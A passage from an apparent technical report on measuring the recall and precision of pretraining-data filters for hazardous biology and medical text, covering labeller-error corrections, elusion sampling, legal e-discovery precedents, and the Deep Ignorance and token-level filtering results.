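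Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison, and their test scores did predict which filters would work. They filtered a corpus with several classifiers in turn, setting each threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens. The classifiers with higher test scores removed more medical ability for the same loss of other abilities. Their labels were noisy, but their test documents came from the collection of web pages they were filtering. For ranking classifiers, imperfect labels on real documents may be more useful than nearly perfect labels on artificial ones, although two studies with different subjects and methods are weak evidence.

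Chen and colleagues settled on the fine-tuned classifier alone. At the threshold they selected, it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. The figure compares the fall with how far the unfiltered model was above the 25% expected from guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing and lowered its accuracy by 9% of the original value. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points, which makes the first reduction 33% plus or minus about 6 points. They also picked the threshold from several they had tried, so this figure probably somewhat overstates the filter's effect.

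The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary science, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results varied across thresholds. The result is encouraging but modest, because the unfiltered model had learned little of the material. Its score of 33.7% is lower than the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer.

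### Correcting for a labeller's errors

Even an inaccurate labeller can give a good estimate of how common something is, provided its error rates are known. Epidemiologists use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. With $\pi$ again the prevalence, and $r$ and $f$ now the labeller's recall and false positive rate, the labeller marks this share of documents as hazardous:

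$$p = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

Solving for the prevalence gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

If 0.1% of items are positive and the labeller has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it will label 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01094 of them positive. This is about 1.1%, or about eleven times the true prevalence. The correction subtracts the false positive rate from this figure and divides by recall minus the false positive rate, which gives (0.01094 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true prevalence.

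This works only if $f$ is known very precisely. Suppose the labeller's false positive rate is really 1.05% and the developer believes it is 1%. The corrected prevalence is then 0.15%, when the true prevalence is 0.1%. If the real rate is 0.9%, the corrected prevalence is below zero. Experts would have to check about 150,000 harmless documents to estimate $f$ to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence. An error in the recall matters far less. If the developer believes the recall is 90% when it is really 95%, the estimate rises only from 0.100% to 0.106%.

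The correction is more practical when hazards are common, as they may be when a language model grades the answers that attackers obtained from a chatbot. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate the judge's two error rates from a human-labelled sample, and their confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both that sample and the main test.

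*Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced another method, which estimates the judge's overall bias directly instead of using its error rates. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and calls 34% of them harmful. On another 500 answers from the same source, the judge calls 34% harmful and experts call 30% harmful. The judge's bias is four percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 30%.

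Combining the judge's grades with the experts' gives a more precise estimate than using the expert grades alone. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 10% of the 500 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 2.9 points, compared with plus or minus 4.0 points from the 500 expert grades alone. To match the combined method without the judge, the experts would have to grade nearly twice as many answers.

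The advantage disappears when hazards are rare. In the example with 0.1% prevalence, the corrected estimate has about ten times the variance of an estimate from the expert labels alone, because the labeller's false alarms far outnumber the real hazards. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. Even with the best possible weight, adding those labels to the expert labels would reduce the variance in this example by only about 8%. Labelling a random sample is a poor use of experts when hazards are this rare, whichever correction the developer applies.

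### When the experts disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well this assumption holds for a task that depends on judgement, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The task differs from spotting hazardous text, but as with borderline hazards, nobody can look up the right answer.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. But among preferences that a researcher held with strong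 confidence after the discussion, agreement with researchers outside that pair was 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five, and they limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They put human agreement on these pairs at 77%. Based on the schedule they describe, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time.

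Models did much worse. Claude Fable 5 matched the human label on 60% of pairs, and the other models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Part of the failure comes from biases that have little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

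Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but performed near chance on TASTE.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection has some support, since Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, though most other models didn't benefit in the same way.

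The correction for prevalence also becomes less reliable as a labeller approaches chance. Its denominator is recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0.94 for the labeller in the earlier example. If a labeller correctly labels 60% of hazardous documents and 60% of harmless ones, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of five percentage points in the estimate. At chance, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information about prevalence, however many the developer collects.

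Models do better at research when they can measure the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate program wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power for experiments. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals. But they suggest that developers should check hazard labels against a measurable outcome where they can. Chen and colleagues discovered that their best-scoring classifier made a poor filter only after they trained models on the filtered text and tested what the models knew.

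## Estimating what a filter missed

Recall is the hardest rate to measure because it depends on how many hazardous documents the filter failed to flag. Labelling more of the flagged documents doesn't reveal that number. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this by comparing two corpora with identical flagged documents. The unflagged documents are all harmless in one corpus and all hazardous in the other. Someone who reads only the flagged documents can't tell which corpus they have, so they can't rule out that every unflagged document is hazardous.

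Lawyers have argued for decades about how to estimate what a search missed. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read, and the other side often doubts that the search found enough. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched files about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Their precision was 79%, and Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall.

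### Testing on known hazards

The easiest method is to collect hazardous documents, run the filter on them and count how many it flags. If it flags $k$ of $n$, the estimated recall is $k/n$. The lower limit of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval is the recall at which a filter would have a 2.5% chance of flagging $k$ or more of the documents, and the upper limit is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of flagging $k$ or fewer.

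If the filter flags 98 of 100 hazardous documents, the interval runs from 93.0% to 99.8%. In the example corpus of 400 million documents, 400,000 of them hazardous, that is about 1,000 to 28,000 misses. If it flags 980 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 96.9% and 98.8%, or 4,900 to 12,300 misses. The common shortcut, $\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$, works badly near 100%, and for 98 out of 100 it gives an impossible upper limit of 100.7%.

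*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) covers several methods for legal searches, including this one, which treats recall as a simple proportion of the relevant documents. This method assumes that the test documents are a random sample of all the relevant ones. A developer's test set usually contains whatever hazardous documents someone managed to find or generate, and the interval doesn't account for that. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hazardous scientific papers but only 80% of hazardous forum posts. On a test set that is 95% papers, its recall is 98%. If the corpus contains 400,000 hazardous documents and half are forum posts, recall falls to 89.5%, and the filter misses 42,000 documents instead of the roughly 8,000 that the test result would imply.

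Unusual harmless documents also make a test set misleading. Suppose a test set is half hazardous documents and half answers to exam questions, and the filter flags 98% of the hazardous documents and 1% of the answers. Its precision on this test set is 99%, compared with 1.2% in the example corpus, where hazards are rare and the filter flags 8% of harmless documents. The choice of harmless documents can also affect recall, because developers often set the threshold by counting false alarms on the test set. If the harmless half instead consists of virology papers that closely resemble the hazardous documents, a developer may raise the threshold to avoid false alarms that would be rare in the corpus, which lowers recall.

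### Sampling what the filter left in

A more direct method is to read a random sample of the unflagged documents, which lawyers call an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of unflagged documents that are relevant. Multiplying the sample's rate by the number of unflagged documents gives an estimate of the misses. A second random sample, from the flagged documents, gives an estimate of the hits, and recall can be estimated from these two figures.

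Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example in which a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Readers label 300 unflagged sentences and find none relevant, which puts the upper limit on relevant sentences the filter missed at 853. They also label 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, which puts the lower limit on relevant sentences it caught at 4,983. With 95% confidence, recall is at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or 85%. If the readers had found two relevant sentences among the 300, the limit on misses would have risen to 1,668 and the lower bound on recall would have fallen to 75%.

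The same method needs far more labels when hazards are rare. If a share $p$ of the unflagged documents is hazardous, a random sample of $n$ contains no hazardous ones with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the example, the filter leaves one hazardous document in about 46,000. Readers would need to label about 138,000 documents, and find all of them harmless, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. At a minute each, this would take 2,300 hours.

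They would probably not get a clean sample either. If the rate is one in 46,000, the sample will contain about three hazardous documents on average, with only a 5% chance of containing none. If they find three, the 95% interval for the total number of misses runs from about 1,600 to 23,400. Treating the filter's 392,000 hits as known puts recall between 94.4% and 99.6%. This is hardly more precise than the result from 100 known hazards, because the width of each interval depends mainly on the number of misses found, which was two in the test set and three here. The advantage of the extra work is that the result doesn't depend on how somebody chose the hazardous documents.

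False positives can easily outnumber three real finds. A labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly mark about 138 harmless documents in the sample as hazardous, bringing the total to 141. If all 141 were counted as hazardous, the estimate would allow for up to 430,000 misses, more than the number of hazardous documents in the whole corpus. Rogan and Gladen's correction would work here only if the developer knew the false positive rate to well within 0.002 percentage points. It is better to have experts recheck all 141 documents, which takes little time. Rechecking can't recover hazardous documents that the labeller passed as harmless. To account for these, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the upper limit on misses by $s$ if the labeller is known to catch at least a share $s$ of hazardous documents.

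There is also a proof that no other way of choosing documents can avoid most of this labeling. Suppose an audit is meant to certify that a filter missed fewer than 8,000 documents. It may certify this wrongly at most 5% of the time, and it must certify it at least 95% of the time when the filter missed nothing. If the filter did miss nothing, the audit must label at least 41,000 unflagged documents on average, even if it uses the labels so far to choose each new document. The result holds without any assumption about where the misses are.

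### Disputes over elusion tests

Legal teams usually sample about 2,400 documents, whatever the size of the collection. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) mentions an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, which comes from a formula for a margin of error of two percentage points. In the example's unflagged pool, two percentage points is over seven million documents. Even if all 2,400 sampled documents were harmless, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 460,000 misses.

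A patent case, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, shows how little such a sample can reveal. Deal Genius searched its emails, sampled 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents the search had left out, and found two relevant ones. The court's special master, Favro, ruled on the dispute in July 2023. The elusion rate was only 0.08%, but by then the pool had grown to 662,502 documents, which implied about 530 relevant ones, with an exact confidence interval of about 70 to 2,000. Deal Genius had produced only 54 documents from its latest searches. O2COOL then proposed one more search query, which found 28 documents, all relevant.

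Favro called the elusion rate potentially "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further query, partly because the sample had contained none of the 28 documents, which raised doubts about its reliability. But a sample of that size would be expected to contain only about 0.1 of them, so their absence is no sign that the sample was faulty. It was too small to find a cluster of 28, but someone who could guess what the missing emails were about found them with a single query. Grossman and Cormack recommend such targeted searches alongside random sampling when relevant documents are rare. These searches can show that a filter has missed a whole category, but not how many documents it has missed overall.

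Parties also disagree about which documents to count. Francis (2021) considered such a dispute in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*. Several chemical companies planned to narrow more than ten million documents with search terms, rank the remaining ones with a classifier, and review them until they reached an estimated recall of 70%. Their recall formula ignored relevant documents that the search terms had excluded or that reviewers had wrongly rejected. The plaintiffs proposed a sample of 5,000 documents from four groups: those found relevant, those reviewers had rejected, those the classifier had ranked too low for review, and those the search terms had excluded. An expert would label all 5,000 without knowing which group each came from. Francis found the companies' methods unreasonable in some critical respects, but advised the court not to impose the plaintiffs' plan.

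In an example from Grossman and Cormack, search terms, a classifier and human reviewers each have a recall of 70%, so only 34% of the relevant documents survive all three steps. Similarly, in a cascade like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, a sample of only the documents that ModernBERT cleared would leave out any hazardous documents that lacked the keywords.

### Sampling by score

Misses are probably more common just below the threshold than among documents with very low scores, so a developer can sample the former more heavily. To keep the estimate unbiased, each find has to count for more if its chance of selection was small:

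$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if document $i$ is hazardous and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the chance that it entered the sample. A hazardous document with a 1-in-200 chance of selection therefore counts as 200 hazardous documents.

Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of the unflagged documents, about 3.7 million, contains 90% of the 8,000 misses. A sample of 20,000 from this group would contain about 39 hazardous documents, enough to estimate the group's misses to within about 30%. A random sample of 40,000 from the whole pool would contain fewer than one on average. But if the developer also samples 20,000 of the remaining 364 million documents and finds nothing hazardous, the upper bound on misses among them, by the rule of three, is still about 55,000. A single hazardous document in that second sample would add about 18,000 to the estimate.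 Weighted sampling therefore measures the misses that the classifier nearly caught well, but does little to rule out many hazardous documents with very low scores.

In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) developed an adaptive version for problems where as few as one item in a million may be positive. It starts with a model's estimate of how likely each item is to be positive, then adjusts each item's chance of being sampled as labels come in. In their experiments, it had a lower average error than earlier methods with the same number of labels.

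Researchers use the same idea to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 randomly varied attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They then made a less safe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

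$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)} \, h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if an automated judge labels answer $x_i$ harmful. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000.

The judge's false alarms also affect the estimate. If it wrongly labeled one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, 10,000 attempts at each question would produce about ten false alarms, and almost every question would seem to get a harmful answer. The judge's false-alarm rate seems to be much lower than that, at least on refusals, because it found no harmful answer from one model, Olmo-3-7B, to 82% of the questions. A more serious limitation is that ordinary rewording of a question could change the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude,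 so an accurate estimate for one wording is of little use for another.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids the unsafe version by sampling from the original model and taking more samples from partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. Both methods estimate a probability. Red-teaming and other searches for failures don't, since finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

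### Planting known hazards

A developer can also insert known hazardous documents into the corpus, count how many the filter removes, and then delete the ones it missed. This takes little work once the documents exist. It also tests the whole process, including steps that a test on clean text would skip, such as extracting text from web pages and truncating long documents. But as with a test set, the result applies to the corpus only if the planted documents resemble the hazards already in it.

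Planting documents reveals more about specific weaknesses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari propose taking a random sample of relevant documents and generating variants of each, such as paraphrases, misspellings or text garbled by scanning. If the developer tests one randomly chosen variant of each of 300 documents and the filter catches them all, the developer can be 97.5% confident that at most 1.2% of such variants escape. This bound applies only to the kinds of variant the developer generated.

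Developers can also use planted documents to test the labellers. If a developer hides 100 known hazards in the elusion sample and the labellers find 95, their recall on such documents is between 89% and 98%. The developer can use this range to correct for hazards the labellers missed, provided the planted documents are no easier to recognise than the real ones.

### Comparing two classifiers

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two classifiers. If the first finds $n_1$ hazardous documents, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both sets, the estimated total is:

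$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The share of the second classifier's hits that the first also flagged, $m/n_2$, estimates the first classifier's recall. In the example corpus, classifiers with recalls of 98% and 95% find 392,000 and 380,000 hazardous documents. If they miss documents independently, 372,400 appear in both sets, and the formula correctly gives the total of 400,000.

However, shared misses make the estimate too low. If neither classifier recognises 1% of the hazardous documents, the overlap rises to about 376,200 and the estimated total falls to 396,000. The first filter then appears to have missed 4,000 documents when it has really missed 8,000, because the method leaves out that 1%. With the correlation of 0.391 from Kohli's study, the filter would appear to have missed only about 2,900.

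Capture-recapture also requires labelling, because the formula counts only truly hazardous documents and most flags are false alarms. If the second classifier flags 8% of harmless documents, independently of the first, about one in 3,900 of the documents that only it flags is hazardous. That is 12 times the rate among all documents the first classifier left unflagged, so the second classifier is useful for finding examples of misses even if the estimated total is wrong.

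Epidemiologists can guarantee independence by drawing one of the two samples at random. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) combines ordinary disease surveillance, which concentrates on people at high risk, with accurate tests of a random sample of the population. The equivalent for a text filter is to have experts label a random sample of documents, which is expensive for the same reason as the elusion test.

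### What a recall claim should state

A recall figure of 98%, reported on its own, could come from any of these methods. The table shows what a reader needs to know to interpret that figure, using invented results for the example corpus.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | All 400 million documents, including those that a keyword search cleared |
| Sampling | 138,000 unflagged documents, drawn at random after the team had finished adjusting the filter |
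| Labeller error | Readers found 95 of 100 planted hazards; experts rechecked 141 other finds and confirmed three |
| Interval | Recall between 94.1% and 99.6% after dividing the misses by 0.95, taking the number of hits as known |
| Language and format | Separate results for each main language, and for papers, forum posts and scanned text |

A developer who reads the filter's misses in a sample will want to fix the filter. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow this, but the repaired filter then needs a fresh sample, since the old one helped to shape it. Labels also need to come from someone independent of the filter. Grossman and Cormack report that when two competent legal teams label the same documents, each typically marks no more than about 70% of those the other calls relevant. Recall far above 70% on a similarly subjective category may therefore mean that one labeller supplied the labels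 for both the filter and the test.

Measuring recall separately for each language and format requires many more known hazardous documents. If a test set has only ten in a given language and the filter catches them all, the 95% interval for recall extends as low as 69%. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% requires a test set of at least 59 hazardous documents, with none missed. Doing this for ten languages with three formats each would require 1,770 documents, and more if the filter missed any.

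When too few examples exist to estimate recall precisely, the developer can at least describe the misses it found. If the filter missed three scanned theses on the same technique, it may have a gap that the team can look for and repair. Three unrelated misses would give the same recall but wouldn't suggest such a gap.

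## Designing a filter for pretraining data

A developer must make most decisions about a filter before anyone can measure its recall, including how many classifiers to run, where to set the threshold, whether to delete whole documents or only parts of them, and what data to use in place of the removed text. *Deep Ignorance* is the best-documented case. O'Brien and colleagues described how they built their filter, published test scores for part of it, and released 18 models that share an architecture but differ in their filtering or later safeguards.

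### Stages

To build the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They then asked the same model whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they kept only terms with at least 40% of their appearances in the forget-set papers rather than in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

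Many of the filter's terms are ordinary laboratory vocabulary. A random sample of 100 includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and the brand name of a DNA extraction kit. One such term is weak evidence of a hazard, so the filter required two to flag a document. It still flagged 8.42% of the web documents, or about 34.5 million.

Long documents are more likely than short ones to reach a count of two. The profanity filter in *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-language model for phones, avoids this problem by removing a document only if the ratio of profane terms exceeds 0.005, or roughly one word in 200. A novel with a few swear words therefore stays in. A ratio would suit a hazard filter less well, because one page of dangerous instructions in a 300-page thesis would barely raise it.

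The second stage has to separate hazardous documents from harmless ones that use the same vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT on 198,184 documents to do this. The papers from WMDP had the most reliable labels, but a web corpus contains many other kinds of document. The team therefore added the machine-written lectures, exams and articles mentioned earlier, along with web pages that the keyword list had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had labelled.

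ModernBERT can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the team split long documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This raises recall on long documents but causes more false alarms. If ModernBERT wrongly flagged 2% of harmless chunks, and these errors were independent, the filter would remove about 18% of harmless ten-chunk documents.

The most compute-intensive version of the pipeline took 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the compute needed to train one model. Rewriting papers with a Llama model took about half of that. Running ModernBERT took only 0.25%, because the keyword list had already cleared more than 90% of the documents.

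The keyword list saved little compute relative to training. ModernBERT has 395 million parameters and needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so reading all 550 billion tokens would have taken about 1.4% of training compute. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.14%. Hazardous documents with fewer than two keywords never reach ModernBERT, so the developer of a large model could catch more of these documents with little extra compute by dropping the keyword list. This would also cause more false alarms, because ModernBERT would have to classify hundreds of millions of harmless pages that the list now clears.

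### Reading the test scores

The published scores are for the keyword list without ModernBERT. On the larger of two test sets, the list had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44%. That set contains 10,809 hazardous documents (36%) and 19,521 harmless ones, so the list flagged about 10,600 hazardous documents. At 44% precision, it must also have flagged about 13,500 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 69%. On the corpus, the list flagged only 8.42% of all documents.

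The smaller test set has no web pages, so subtracting its results from those of the larger one shows where the false alarms came from:

| Test documents | Hazardous | Share flagged | Harmless | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites of papers | 9,782 | 98% | 12,884 | 53% |
| Web pages | 1,027 | 100% | 6,637 | 100% |
| All | 10,809 | 98% | 19,521 | 69% |

The figure for the web pages is 100% only because the list had selected them. The other harmless documents are mostly biology papers and rewrites of them, which share much of the list's vocabulary, whereas an ordinary web page about football or mortgages contains none of it.

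The 44% therefore comes from a test with unusually difficult harmless documents and an unusually large share of hazardous ones, and it doesn't apply to the corpus. The 8.42% doesn't give the precision either. If $\pi$ is the prevalence and $r$ the recall, then on the corpus:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{0.0842}$$

Nobody knows what fraction of documents, $\pi$, is hazardous. At 98% recall, the filter's precision would be 1.2% if one document in 1,000 were hazardous, 12% if one in 100 were, and 47% if one in 25 were.

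Llama 3.3 70B labeled about 75,000 of the flagged web pages and marked 11% of them as hazardous. If those pages were a random sample and every label was right, the list's precision on the corpus would be about 11%, and about 1% of the corpus would be hazardous. But if Llama caught 95% of the hazardous pages and wrongly marked 5% of the harmless ones, Rogan and Gladen's correction would lower the precision estimate to 7%. ModernBERT, with its threshold at 0.5, also removed about 11% of the flagged pages, but it was trained on Llama's labels, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

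O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure their filters' performance on the corpus, because labelling enough of it was too difficult. They say the false positive rates are probably high.

### What the filtered models knew

The team's main comparison was between a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter removed everything the keyword list flagged. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used ModernBERT, which cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

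The unfiltered model scored 43.2% on the 868 WMDP biology questions that remained after the team removed the easily guessed ones. The strong filter lowered this to 34.7% and the weak filter to 33.9%, so each removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The team also ran a cloze version of the test with 1,076 questions, in which the model doesn't see the answer options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. The unfiltered model scored 36% on this version, and both filtered models scored at about chance level.

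Exam technique may explain why the filtered models stayed above chance on the multiple-choice version, because the 868 questions still include any that only two of the three test models had guessed. The filters might also have lowered scores by removing exam-like text, leaving the models unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, which suggests that the filtered model really knew less.

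O'Brien and colleagues infer from the near-chance scores that their filters' recall is high enough. That is reasonable for the knowledge that WMDP covers. However, the forget set that supplied the keywords includes papers that were used to write WMDP's questions. A filter built from those papers should do especially well on this test, and the scores provide little evidence about threats that WMDP leaves out.

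The weak filter is a poor test of whether a more selective filter works as well, because it used ModernBERT for only a small part of training. The team also trained models with other combinations. Their scores, which EleutherAI lists on its page for the models, differ by less than a point from those above.

| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | WMDP multiple choice | WMDP cloze | General tests |
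|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list | List and ModernBERT | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and ModernBERT | Keyword list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |
| List and ModernBERT | List and ModernBERT | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and ModernBERT, threshold 0.5 | List and ModernBERT, threshold 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |

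With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score is uncertain by about three points either way, which is too imprecise to rank the four filters between the top and bottom rows of the table. Using ModernBERT throughout worked about as well as deleting everything the keyword list flagged, and it kept more of the harmless text.

The bottom row shows the effect of raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5. At 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents in the first phase, about a ninth of what the keyword list alone removed, yet it lowered both WMDP scores by about 60% as much as the keyword list did. The documents that ModernBERT scored highest evidently mattered most, but removing only those documents left the cloze score above chance.

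About a third of ModernBERT's training documents were hazardous, probably a far larger share than in the corpus, so its scores can't be read as probabilities for web pages, and a score of 0.0105 doesn't mean that a page has a 1% chance of being hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues settled on this value after little tuning, and they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, and no filter lowered it by more than about half a point. Much of the variation comes from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during the last phase of training, so the apparent gains from some filters may not be meaningful. On MMLU, the general exam mentioned earlier, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points and the weak filter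 by 0.1. MMLU includes questions on virology and genetics, so part of that drop may be intended.

### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest, but a model can still learn from a short passage in an otherwise harmless document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

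Researchers have tried two ways of filtering single tokens. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context, but the training algorithm ignores its predictions of them. With replacement, the algorithm also swaps each flagged token for a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences intact, though the model may still form some internal representation of the flagged words. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

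Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by setting each method's threshold to remove a chosen share of all tokens, from 3% to 50%. They trained a model of 521 million parameters on each version of the corpus and measured its loss, or how badly it predicted text. For the same increase in medical loss, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did. They then varied the thresholds across a range of model sizes. Stricter thresholds gave large models a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, but also raised the loss on non-medical text.

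They also expressed the effect as a slowdown in compute:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token replacement and about 30-fold for document filtering. The model trained with token replacement therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

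The 7,000 figure is probably less precise than the 30. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size, and the largest model used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to rely on extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any in the series.

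Loss may also overstate how well loss masking works, because masking acts directly on what loss measures. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exams and open questions. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On open questions about health, the token-filtered models' answers scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a weaker effect. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

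The choice also affected how well the models learned to refuse medical questions and answer everything else when Rathi and Radford trained them to do so. The model trained with token replacement refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and hardly any other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This would also explain why the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

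A token classifier has to read the whole corpus and judge words in context, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computing one. To use the context on both sides of each word, Rathi and Radford trained a pair of small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Half of the training text came from medical papers. On web documents, the classifier built on these models had an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT. A developer may therefore get a better filter by training a small model on the subject than by using a general one.

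Medicine may be an easy case for token filtering because it has so much specialised vocabulary. A dangerous laboratory protocol could consist mostly of ordinary verbs, quantities and temperatures, so a classifier that recognised only technical terms would leave the procedure in the training data.

### What replaces the removed text

Removing text leaves less training data, which could lower a model's scores for reasons unrelated to the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by training their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. For the weak filter, they also replaced the documents removed from the last phase of training with others that contained the keywords but that ModernBERT had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

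O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget-set papers with wrong facts, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. In one version the changes were subtle, and in another they were so crude that the text was partly nonsense. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' WMDP scores. They suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at guessing.

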